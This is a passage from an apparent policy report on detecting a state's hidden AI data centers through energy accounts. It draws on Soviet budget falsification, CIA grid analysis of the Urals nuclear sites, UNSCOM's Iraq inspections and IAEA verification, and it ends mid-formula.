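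The practice probably began before 1960. Former officials later put defence spending for that year at 15.3 billion rubles, while the published figure was 9.3 billion. Harrison argues that such a large gap could not have opened quickly. The defence figure in the budget was therefore false for about three decades.

The Soviet Union had also done this in the early 1930s, during disarmament talks in Geneva. By 1932 officials were hiding two thirds of defence spending under civilian headings. They kept true defence accounts for the Politburo, the party's top committee, and false ones for the public and most other officials. This was the double book-keeping that Bergson thought unusual, but it covered only one budget line, not the whole economy. The government returned to fairly truthful figures in 1936, after hopes for disarmament had collapsed.

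Harrison collected the estimates of defence spending in 1980.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, recalculated on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 107 | 17.3% |

Western analysts knew that 17.1 billion rubles could not pay for armed forces comparable to America's, but their own estimates differed by a factor of more than two. The CIA estimated the quantities of weapons and other military resources and multiplied them by estimated prices. William Lee, a former CIA employee, used a consistency check instead. He took the output of the Soviet machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian users received, and assumed the rest was weapons. Harrison warns that such a remainder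 can be badly wrong. A 1937 document shows that Soviet officials were already worried that outsiders could use this method to calculate weapons purchases from certain industrial figures.

A figure from inside the Soviet system changed the debate more than either method did. In the mid-1970s Western intelligence obtained a Soviet total of 50 billion rubles for defense spending in 1970, more than twice the CIA's estimate. The CIA raised its estimate but insisted it would have done so anyway.

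Gorbachev's figure of 77.3 billion rubles may not be the true total either. CIA analysts thought military spending in 1989 could have been as high as 130 to 160 billion, because the official figure might have left out subsidies to the arms industry. They suspected that the Soviet government itself didn't know the full amount.

Keeping the secret seems to have required very few people. Senior Russian military sources said only four had access to the true total: the party leader, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Gorbachev remembered "two or three" people. Lower officials presumably followed instructions to book tanks under the national economy and never needed to add up the total.

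The Soviet Union's false military budget became a problem when Gorbachev wanted other governments to believe him. According to Harrison's *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, the leadership decided in principle to release more information in autumn 1986, but senior officials delayed it for another two and a half years. Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, feared that the true figure would look too low to be credible, and that defending it would mean revealing Soviet prices and wages too. Another official proposed working out an acceptable number from what Western countries spent. When the new figure came out, sceptics immediately asked what was still missing. A state that admitted to a hidden data center could have similar difficulty persuading others to accept its corrected accounts.

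The false Soviet budget lasted partly because no inspector could demand to see what was under the "national economy" heading. It never convinced Western governments, but it hid more than a tenth of all state spending. By contrast, a 1 GW data center would use less than 0.1% of China's electricity, so a state could relabel that electricity without making its totals look absurd.

### Many records under one authority

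A verifier should count both the records and the people and organisations that keep them. Omitting electricity use from a coal-powered country's accounts requires five changes. A state-owned company that runs both the grid and the power plants could make three of them, and a mining company would make the fourth. The fifth, to the emissions figure, follows from the change to the coal figure. A ministry that supervises both companies could arrange all five with a single order.

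A long list of sources can seem more independent than it is. Myllyvirta estimates China's emissions using data from the statistics bureau, the energy administration, customs, the China Electricity Council, the oil company Sinopec and a commercial data provider, Wind Information. The first three are government bodies. The state also controls Sinopec and most of the large power companies that the council represents, and some of his Wind Information data come from the council. These sources are good enough for tracking emissions, but one government could influence nearly all of them.

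A single office can thoroughly blend secret figures into ordinary ones, as happened in Soviet censuses. Tolts explains that officials counted soldiers, prisoners and the residents of secret towns separately, then mixed them into the general results so that nobody could extract the original numbers. They spread prisoners' census forms across different parts of the region where the prisoners were held. In 1989 these groups totaled at least 6.7 million people, or 2.3% of the population.

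The blending still left traces. The secret additions to the 1939 census distorted the recorded ethnic make-up of some provinces, apparently by accident. Officials had made the totals fit but overlooked the ethnicity of the people they added. Similarly, if a state booked a data center's electricity to offices, those offices would appear to use unusually large amounts of power at three in the morning.

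### How long a group can keep a secret

Every extra person who knows about a false account might reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, developed a simple model of this risk to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. Then:

- Yearly chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N
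- Chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−t × yearly chance of a leak)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The formula treats a yearly probability as a rate, so it never predicts more than one leak a year, but this matters only for very large groups. Grimes notes in *Correction* (2016) that the exposure equation holds only if the group's size stays constant. A constant size is a reasonable assumption for energy accounts that a state has to falsify every year.

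To estimate p, Grimes used three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For PRISM he assumed 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. For the FBI he assumed 500 people and six years, which gives 245 in a million. The table applies both rates to a secret that must last ten years.

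| People who know | Chance of exposure at the PRISM rate | Chance of exposure at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 500 | 2% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |

A state that accepts at most a 5% risk of exposure over ten years can let 1,257 people in on the secret at the lower rate, but only about 20 at the higher rate.

The model also gives a rough estimate of the risk added by the false accounts, which is fairly small compared with the risk from running the data center. Suppose 500 people already know about the data center because they built it or work there. If relabelling brings in another five, the chance of exposure within ten years at the FBI rate rises from 68.4% to 68.8%. If omission brings in 50, it rises to about 72%.

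Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises several objections to Grimes's model. Grimes estimated p, the leak rate per person, only from secrets that came out, so his estimate would be too high if many secrets never do. He also counted everyone in an institution instead of only the people who knew, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 NSA staff had known about PRISM, the leak rate per person would have been about a hundred times higher.

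Counting everyone in an institution as a conspirator also affects the predictions. Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have known about a faked moon landing, and calculated a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. Hagen suggests that a few hundred might have been enough. With 300 people and the same leak rate, it would take about 2,400 years to reach a 95% chance. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, similarly concludes that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. In the case of hidden electricity use, a clerk who books a data center's electricity to an office park may not know that anything is being concealed.

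Hagen's other main objection is that leaks often expose nothing. A telephone company technician alleged in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. An employee who has a copy of the true accounts is therefore much more useful to a verifier than one who can only describe them.

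All three of Grimes's cases also come from a country with a free press. Harrison writes in *Secrecy* that Soviet officials learned to keep some secrets even from each other. The state could protect some secrets only by threatening severe punishment, though officials were surprisingly careless with others. The Moscow Times' *Can Official Russian Statistics Be Trusted?* (2025) reports that few insiders in Russia will speak candidly about false statistics, so the evidence comes mainly from traces in the data. Leak rates in countries without a free press may well be lower than either of Grimes's figures, though nobody has measured them.

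### Publishing nothing

A state can avoid this trouble by not publishing the figure, because it then has no records to alter and no false numbers to keep consistent.

Soviet statisticians published no national infant mortality rates after 1975. The official rate had risen from 26.4 deaths per 1,000 births in 1973 to 31.4 in 1976. For years the statistical yearbook instead repeated the same sentence about child survival. Some regions with better results, such as the Baltic republics, continued to publish their rates, which gave outsiders a hint about the rest. Western demographers noticed the missing data but couldn't tell exactly why each series had disappeared. Tolts found that the government withheld infant mortality for political reasons, while the military had insisted on hiding the population's age structure.

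China's government stopped publishing monthly curtailment figures in March 2026. This makes checking harder for now, because a verifier could compare monthly figures for each province with the local wind and sunshine, whereas a six-month national average hides most of that variation. The gap is not evidence that anyone is hiding a data center. Myllyvirta thinks officials may be revising the indicator, and a better one would help verifiers.

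An agreement could require each state to publish specific figures by set deadlines, such as monthly generation, coal use and curtailment by province. A state that changed a definition would have to publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for a year or two. If a figure didn't arrive, the verifier could demand an explanation without first finding a discrepancy. A state with something to hide would then have to choose between obviously breaching the agreement and publishing a false figure that has to agree with its other records.

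An agreement should fix the period, units and method for each figure in advance, because officials can mislead people with true numbers. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev declared that life expectancy had reached 70. Statisticians normally calculated it over two years, which gave 69.3 or 69.4, so in the 1970s they published a four-year average of 69.50, which rounds up to 70.

Some states will object that monthly data for each province are too sensitive to publish. They could give the figures to the verifier in confidence, but outside researchers could not then check them. Outsiders found the false labels on China's oil imports by using public data.

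## Narrowing the check to a region or a site

A load too small to notice in national totals can be a large share of its region's electricity. The best documented example is a uranium enrichment plant in the Urals. The CIA estimated its electricity use in 1959, even though Soviet censors treated the region's power supply as a secret. The plant drew about 1,000 MW, or 8.76 TWh over a full year. That was about 3.7% of national generation in 1958, which the official Soviet statistical yearbook for 1963 gives as 235 TWh.

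Power stations in the Urals had a total capacity of about 6,500 MW around that time, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961). The center was the American office that analysed spy photographs. If these stations ran for as many hours a year as the Soviet average, they generated about 28.5 TWh, and the enrichment plant used 31% of it. Even if they ran much longer, for 6,000 hours a year, the plant's share was 22%.

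### Two ways to estimate the power

The plant stood at Verkh Neyvinsk, north of the city of Sverdlovsk. It enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and needs enormous amounts of electricity. CIA analysts wanted to know how much electricity the plant used because that would help them estimate how much bomb material it made. They also wanted to know how much was used at Kyshtym, where the Soviet Union produced plutonium, and at a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose they didn't know.

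In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt, a nuclear analyst at the agency who took part in the work, describes the two methods it used. The agency's economists estimated how much electricity an area generated and subtracted their estimate of what its ordinary users needed. The remainder was the atomic plants' share.

Subtracting ordinary use from generation can reveal a hidden load only if that load is large compared with the errors in the regional figures. If the economists could estimate generation and ordinary use to within 5% each, with independent errors, the remainder for the Urals, where average output was about 3,250 MW, would be uncertain by about 200 MW, a fifth of what Verkh Neyvinsk drew. For the whole Soviet Union, the uncertainty would be about 1,900 MW, nearly twice the plant's load. Even in the Urals, the remainder would combine all the secret users, and the uncertainty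 would be larger than Kyshtym's load.

Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled power flows around Boston, tried to work out which power stations and lines supplied each site. A site can't use more power than its lines can carry or the stations feeding them can generate. If a station has no other large customer, most of its output must go to the site. This method gives a separate figure for each site, but Reeves needed a map of the grid, and the only serious descriptions of the whole network he could get were two German military intelligence reports from 1944. Lowenhaupt recalls that CIA managers doubted whether either method, or both together, would ever produce reliable estimates.

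### Reading a censored photograph

In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. A diagram of the Urals grid covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant, how large an area the diagram covered, or which way was north.

Reeves started with the Kama hydroelectric station, which he could recognise by its connections. A Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of the lines leaving the station, and the same arrangement appeared in the lower left corner of the photograph. Other publications reported that two 220-kilovolt (kV) lines ran from Kama to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk. Reeves followed those lines across the wall to find South, then traced another line from there to the South Urals power station.

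Reeves could check these identifications by counting generators. A British delegation had visited two of the stations in 1957 and seen five generators at one and eight at the other. The panels he had matched to them showed five and eight dots. He later found a reference to generator number nine at the Nizhnyaya Tura power station, whose panel had nine dots.

To find the atomic sites on the diagram, Reeves looked for large substations that no nearby city needed. He found three candidates in roughly the right places. The dots on their panels might have stood for transformers or switches. If they were transformers, he could have counted them to estimate the power passing through each substation. He judged that they were switches, so he based his estimates on the lines and power stations instead.

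### A line too short to reach Sverdlovsk

The supply to Verkh Neyvinsk was hard to trace because the lines leaving Nizhnyaya Tura, more than 100 miles north of Sverdlovsk, lay outside the cropped photograph. The Soviet technical press had reported two 220 kV lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one line reaching South from that direction.

Reeves first had to locate South, because he didn't know its position to within 20 miles. He considered whether "South" was a cover name for the enrichment plant's own substation. A photograph from an American camera balloon that had drifted across the Soviet Union settled the question. It showed the lines from Kama passing west of Sverdlovsk much farther south than he had expected, so South had to be well south of the city. The reported length of the line from South to Kamensk, 85 miles, also fitted that position.

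The missing line appeared in a 1958 Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals. The book said that the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long and entered service in August 1951. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk. Coordinates in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's report confirm that the line was too short to reach Sverdlovsk. They put Sverdlovsk about 125 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura in a straight line and Verkh Neyvinsk about 94.

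The published length was therefore right, but the destination was wrong or at least incomplete. Reeves measured several other lines on the map, compared them with press reports of how many miles of line workers had built each quarter or year, and could account for all the figures. He concluded that two 220 kV lines ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Verkh Neyvinsk and that only one continued to South.

Two later finds supported this. From another copy of the *Ogonëk* photograph, cropped slightly higher, Lowenhaupt inferred that Verkh Neyvinsk had a 220 kV substation. A balloon recovered from the water in Iceland had photographed the route of the lines, which bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. He took this as proof that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply the two atomic sites.

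### The estimates and the work behind them

Reeves could now say that three 220 kV lines and seven 110 kV lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. He gave his estimates in April 1959. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | Range | What the U-2 photographs showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW | 850–1,150 MW (±15%) | The estimate was about 10% too high |
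| Kyshtym | 150 MW | 105–195 MW (±30%) | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Not given | Substations as Reeves had described them, at a nuclear weapons factory and store |

If the estimate was 10% too high, Verkh Neyvinsk drew about 910 MW, well inside Reeves's range. But the comparison figure came from analysts studying photographs, not from a meter, so the check shows only that two indirect methods agreed to within 10%. Nobody checked the figure for Kyshtym this way.

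The work took about eight months. Reeves spent three months making sense of the details in the photograph and two more working out what they implied. By his own count, which Lowenhaupt thought might be low, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Many of the prisoner reports and ground photographs existed only because he had asked for them two years earlier. He and the economists spent another year reconstructing the sites' power supply from 1947 to 1957. This was a small effort for a government, but it depended on someone who knew how control rooms worked and could read Russian.

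### What made the Urals favourable

Reeves already knew where to look, so electricity records helped the CIA measure the Urals nuclear sites rather than discover them. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that he was proposing a reconnaissance flight over the sites as early as 1949. The agency located another enrichment plant, near Tomsk in Siberia, mainly from the account of a German prisoner who had worked nearby as a tailor. Traces of enriched uranium on a fur hat from Tomsk showed that the plant was enriching uranium.

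Unexplained electricity was much less informative when analysts had no site in mind. In 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center searched the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for the region's large generating capacity. It found none in the cloud-free areas. Near the town of Arti, its analysts saw what were probably two 110 kV lines disappearing under cloud, in an area where maps showed no industry that needed them. They had some information suggesting a chemical plant, but could only recommend looking again.

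The Soviet censor had also failed to make separate publications agree. Each article passed censorship, but Reeves could combine a magazine photograph with a trade journal and an anniversary book. He also had a 1948 journal report on plans to expand the region's power supply, and he correctly assumed that these plans showed how the atomic sites would be supplied. A state today could use software to find such contradictions before publishing, but it couldn't correct publications already held abroad.

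Even with an accurate power figure, the CIA couldn't tell how much uranium the plant enriched. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably good estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants, but its estimates of their efficiency were still very uncertain. It also failed to notice that the Soviet Union was installing centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk. Centrifuges need perhaps a twentieth of the electricity that diffusion does for the same enrichment.

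Podvig (2011) estimates in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* that a centrifuge plant built there in 1964–66 raised the site's enrichment capacity by about 40%. If the plant used a twentieth as much electricity per unit of enrichment as the existing equipment, it would have increased the site's power use by only about 2%, too little to detect with an estimate that has a 15% margin of error. A verifier estimating a data center's computing from its power draw faces the same problem.

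### The same check on a modern grid

A data center in a province that uses 500 TWh a year would have to draw 13 to 18 GW to match the enrichment plant's share of the Urals supply. That is about three times the draw of all of China's AI chips at the end of 2025. A 1 GW data center would use less than 2% of the province's electricity and would fall below the 1.9 GW threshold for a provincial check with a 1% error.

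The verifier therefore has to examine smaller areas. In a district whose ordinary users draw 500 MW on average, a 1 GW data center would triple demand. A 100 MW data center would make up a sixth of the total, and subtraction with 5% errors would leave an uncertainty of about 40 MW. But a large country has many such districts, and checking them all would produce many false alarms. As in the Urals, the verifier should use other evidence, such as chip shipments or an unusual building, to choose which districts to check.

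Reconstructing the network is easier than it was for Reeves, because commercial satellites now photograph transmission lines and substations anywhere in the world. His method of looking for a substation larger than its surroundings need should still work for a data center in a remote area. It would work less well on the edge of a big city or beside a smelter, where a large supply looks normal. Large sites are also less conspicuous now because they need fewer lines. A single 500 kV circuit can carry about as much power as Verkh Neyvinsk used, so a 1 GW site might have two or three lines instead of ten. A site that generates all its own power may have no transmission lines.

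For a district under suspicion, a verifier would need:

- **Generation:** the output of each power plant, hourly if possible.
- **Flows across the boundary:** meter readings for every line entering or leaving the district.
- **Network:** the position, voltage, transformer capacity and opening date of each large substation, and the length and endpoints of each line.
- **Large customers:** the name, substation and monthly use of everyone who draws more than about 10 MW.
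- **Hourly load at each substation:** this would pick out demand that doesn't fall at night.

Generation and boundary flows give the district's total supply, so they are the figures most worth measuring independently. The verifier would ideally install its own meters. Otherwise, it could use readings from a neighbouring country's grid operator and satellite estimates of power plant output, although the satellite estimates are much rougher. The customer list is the easiest item to falsify, but the verifier can check it against the network data. For example, a 300 MVA substation serving a supposed office park would need an explanation.

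Grid operators already hold most of these data. If a government considers a complete grid map too sensitive to release, an agreement could let the verifier request the records for a limited number of districts each year. The government would then learn which districts the verifier suspected, so the verifier should choose some of the districts at random.

The verifier should also start saving published grid maps, plant lists and line lengths before an agreement takes effect. Reeves solved the puzzle of the 220 kV lines by using the length of one that had opened seven years before he began. However, saved copies would be of little direct help with a data center built after the last copy was saved.

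## Following up a discrepancy

Suppose a verifier finds that the power plants in one province burned 4 million tonnes more coal last year than their reported generation explains. Supplying a hidden gigawatt all year would take about that much coal, but poorer coal or a new district heating scheme could cause the same mismatch. A discrepancy above the alarm level is therefore a reason to ask questions, and most such discrepancies will probably have innocent explanations.

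UN weapons inspectors followed up discrepancies of this kind in Iraq for more than a decade. One discrepancy helped expose a secret biological weapons programme in 1995. Others helped persuade governments in 2002 and 2003 that Iraq was hiding weapons it no longer had.

### From a mismatch to a visit

The verifier should first recheck the comparison. The two figures may cover different months, use different units or leave out different power plants, as China's two totals for 2025 generation did.

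A state can also use a difference in coverage as a convenient excuse. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), its inspectors found an Iraqi document in July 1998 showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away from the chief inspector. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) reports that Iraq later said the document left out three airbases whose records no longer existed. Inspectors were still looking into this when the 2003 war began. Such an explanation is useful only if it includes something inspectors can check, such as surviving records from another base.

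If the mismatch remains, the verifier asks the state about it. A narrow question works better than a broad one. The verifier could ask for each plant's monthly coal deliveries, laboratory tests of the coal and heat sales, and set a deadline for the reply, rather than ask why the province burned so much coal.

The third step is to get records from outsiders, such as coal exporters, turbine makers or a neighbouring country's grid operator. There is a good case for doing this before questioning the state, because questions reveal what the verifier knows. UNSCOM complained that Iraq released documents only in response to information the inspectors already had. A government that doesn't know which foreign records the verifier holds takes a bigger risk when it invents an answer.

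The last step is to send inspectors, who can check whether a building contains servers, read the meter at its substation and compare the reading with the utility's books. The operator could switch the servers off before the visit, but could hardly remove them all from a gigawatt data center in a few days.

### How the IAEA combines its evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes similar comparisons all the time, and doesn't wait for an alarm. In a process called State evaluation, it reviews each country's nuclear activities roughly once a year. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the three streams of information that it uses:

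- **State-provided information:** what the government declares, either because it must or because it chooses to.
- **Safeguards activities:** what the agency's own inspectors measure and observe.
- **Other relevant information:** news, scientific papers, the agency's databases and what other governments report.

Analysts compare the streams with each other. For example, they can check a declared stock of uranium against inspectors' measurements, and a declared research programme against published papers. For energy accounts, the first stream would be the energy balance and the list of large electricity customers, the second would be meter readings and site visits, and the third would be exporters' records and satellite images.

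Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail. One of these, the Open Source Information System, uses keywords related to nuclear technology to collect articles, reports and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst then confirms or discards each item, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, since they wouldn't need anyone's permission.

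The second tool is voluntary reporting, in which states send the IAEA extra trade data or report more often than they have to. Krawec rates an AI version as moderately feasible. The third is the physical inventory listing, an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a site. For AI, a data center's operator would confidentially submit a list of every chip, server and cooling system in it. Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three because it needs an international body with the power to demand the lists.

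A hardware inventory that inspectors can count is probably more useful for following up a discrepancy than a database of public information. A verifier using the database will find plenty of new questions about a state's electricity use but settle few of them, and an inventory would settle many. The IAEA can resolve discrepancies largely because it has both states' declarations and the right to check them. A verifier with only public information would often be unable to confirm or rule out a suspicion.

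### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme and admitted only to a small research project, with ten people working on three kinds of bacteria. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks and other governments, and tried to account for the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but a weapons plant needs tonnes.

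The inspectors learned that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth media in 1988. Iraq said that the agency had bought it for the Ministry of Health, to use in hospital laboratories. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a collection of extracts from UN reports, shows how badly this fitted the facts:

| | Hospital use | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
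| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year for the whole country | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg, because an opened package soon spoils | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | Many, some used much more than others | A few, not including those hospitals used most |
| Shelf life | Under 1,000 kg used in five years | Guaranteed for four to five years |

At the rate the hospitals used growth media, the shipment would have lasted at least 195 years. The media were also suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, and Iraq had already admitted studying both.

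Iraq replied that the quantity and the packaging were a one-off mistake. An extra zero on the order would have explained only the quantity, and someone would also have had to choose the wrong drums and the wrong products. UNSCOM later established that in 1991 officials had moved much of the remaining media to Kimadia, a company in the Ministry of Health, and afterwards made an inventory card giving 1989 as the arrival date. In 1992 they asked regional health departments to sign false receipts for the media that the weapons programme had used up. The paperwork placed the missing drums in hospitals in areas where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace them. Iraq presented such documents as genuine in March 1995 and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

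The false receipts made the books balance, much as a false stock increase would in a coal account. The deception failed because Iraq couldn't change the size of the drums or the hospitals' known needs.

### The admission of July 1995

UNSCOM's inspectors looked for evidence beyond the growth media. They interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and studied Al Hakam, a remote factory that Iraq said made animal feed. They also found that Iraq had bought a dryer that made particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to spreading germs through the air but not to the pesticide Iraq said the dryer was for. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied.

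In April 1995, UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that Iraq couldn't show that its purchases of the materials were legitimate, and that there was a high risk it had bought them, and used some of them, for weapons. The inspectors reported what the evidence made likely and did not claim to have found a weapon.

UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz then offered to address the biological question in late June if inspectors first declared the chemical, missile and nuclear questions closed. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but said it had never put them into weapons. It kept to that story until Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August. Within ten days Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

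Iraq admitted production after inspectors confronted it with a mismatch it couldn't explain, five weeks before the defection that revealed the weapons. This is the best precedent for cross-checking a state's energy accounts, but it was an unusually easy case because imports were nearly 200 times the claimed annual use. The coal needed to generate a hidden gigawatt in China would stand out far less.

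### Books that balanced too well

Iraq still had to explain where all the growth media had gone. The table shows, in kilograms, what Iraq declared in 1997 for the four main types and UNSCOM's estimate of the minimum still unaccounted for.

| Growth medium | Acquired | Used for weapons | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | UNSCOM's minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
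| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures for growth media add up suspiciously well, exactly for three of the four types and to within 1 kg for yeast extract. UNSCOM found that Iraq had calculated the amounts used from its own poorly documented estimates of how much agent it had produced. The 705 kg of lost peptone looked like a number chosen to bring the balance to zero. Iraq said thieves had taken most of it from a school where staff stored equipment during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe that no growth media had ever been there.

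UNSCOM's own figures were uncertain too. It calculated the gap by taking the imports it knew about and subtracting what inspectors had destroyed in 1996 and what Iraq said it had used or lost, except for losses UNSCOM didn't believe. But Iraq had opened most of the yeast extract and peptone containers, and some were mislabelled, so the inspectors could say only that they had destroyed between 200 and 470 kg of peptone.

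The four gaps add up to 2,160 kg, about 5% of the 43 tonnes that Iraq is known to have imported. Unlike the 1995 discrepancy, which was a confirmed purchase with no believable purpose, this one was only what was left after the inspectors subtracted several rough estimates from each other.

### From a gap to a stockpile

Small gaps looked alarming when expressed as the amount of weapons the missing material could make. UNSCOM calculated that 520 kg of yeast extract was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared. In September 2002 a British government dossier listed growth media and up to 3,000 tonnes of chemical precursors among the items inspectors could not account for. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had not accounted for material that could make more than 25,000 litres of anthrax.

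The missing yeast extract implies hidden anthrax only if the extract existed, Iraq used it to make anthrax rather than wasting it, and the anthrax survived for twelve years. The 26,000 litres is the most anthrax Iraq could have made from the missing extract, and isn't evidence that it made any.

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, made a more careful case in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The report found that the accounts for growth media balanced overall to within a few percent. But producing 7,000 litres of anthrax would need only 140 kg of yeast extract, or 0.3% of all the media imported, so even a balance that close could not rule it out.

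UNMOVIC also had positive evidence of extra production. Earlier inspectors had found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had never made any. A scientist there said the plant's fermenters, tanks for growing bacteria, had been running in January 1991. Together with those at Al Hakam, they could have made about 7,000 litres in two weeks. Other information that UNMOVIC considered credible pointed to the same quantity. Adding the roughly 3,400 litres that Iraq said it had left after filling its weapons gives about 10,000 litres.

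Iraq said it had destroyed its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam in the summer of 1991. UNMOVIC thought this improbable, since inspectors might have arrived there at any time, and concluded that about 10,000 litres had probably escaped destruction and "may still exist". This last step was the weakest, because a false account of where and when Iraq destroyed the anthrax doesn't show that Iraq kept it.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned the scientists. In 2004 it reported finding no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only small numbers of old chemical shells. It also reported that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992. Scientists told the group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it, so UNMOVIC was right to doubt the official story.

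### Destruction without records

Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in the summer of 1991 caused much of this trouble. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to destroy its weapons under UN supervision. Iraq initially decided to hide some of them, but after IAEA inspectors photographed hidden nuclear equipment, it destroyed many without telling anyone. It later said the destruction was "entirely unrecorded", since nobody had expected to need proof.

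By 1995 Iraq said it had imported 250 tons of one ingredient for the nerve agent VX and 200 tons of another. It said it had scattered 247 tons of the first over open land and in pits, and that bombing had destroyed 213 tons of the second, which is more than it said it had imported. UNSCOM inspectors found traces of both chemicals at the places Iraq named, which confirmed that Iraq had got rid of some of each there but couldn't show how much. Ingredients for at least 200 tons of VX remained unaccounted for, and Iraq couldn't have measured them again even if it was being completely honest.

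Iraq made its position much worse by lying about the destruction it had carried out. It declared 89 missiles destroyed when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was making its own missile engines. It scattered about 25 extra nosecones at one site so that inspectors would count enough warheads. For years it said it had destroyed certain launchers in July 1991, then changed the date to October after UNSCOM found that aerial and satellite images contradicted the claim. After catching Iraq in so many false statements, inspectors had little reason to believe it when it truthfully said that most of the weapons were gone. In a 1995 letter to the Security Council, Iraq said it had kept no banned weapons since the end of 1991 (United Nations, 1995).

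In April 2003, before anyone knew the outcome, Conetta questioned the inspectors' basic assumption that Iraq could produce a full and consistent account if it wanted to, even after two wars and with records that were poor to begin with. Conetta noted that the Pentagon has chronic trouble with its own accounts even in peacetime.

The imported missiles were a much better test of Iraq's account than growth media and chemicals, which can disappear into the ground. Missiles leave numbered metal parts behind, and UNSCOM was satisfied that it could account for 817 of the 819 that Iraq had bought. The supplier provided the serial numbers of engines and other parts, independent sources confirmed many of the launches, and inspectors dug up the remains of engines.

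### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa's position in 1991 was similar in some ways. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and declared its stock of enriched uranium to the IAEA. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The IAEA had to work out whether the declared stock included all the enriched uranium the country had ever made.

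Most of the highly enriched uranium came from a pilot plant near Pretoria that had run, with interruptions, from the late 1970s until 1990. Inspectors went through years of its operating records and interviewed the people who had run it. They then compared the uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, that had entered the plant with the amounts in its products and its waste:

- Uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

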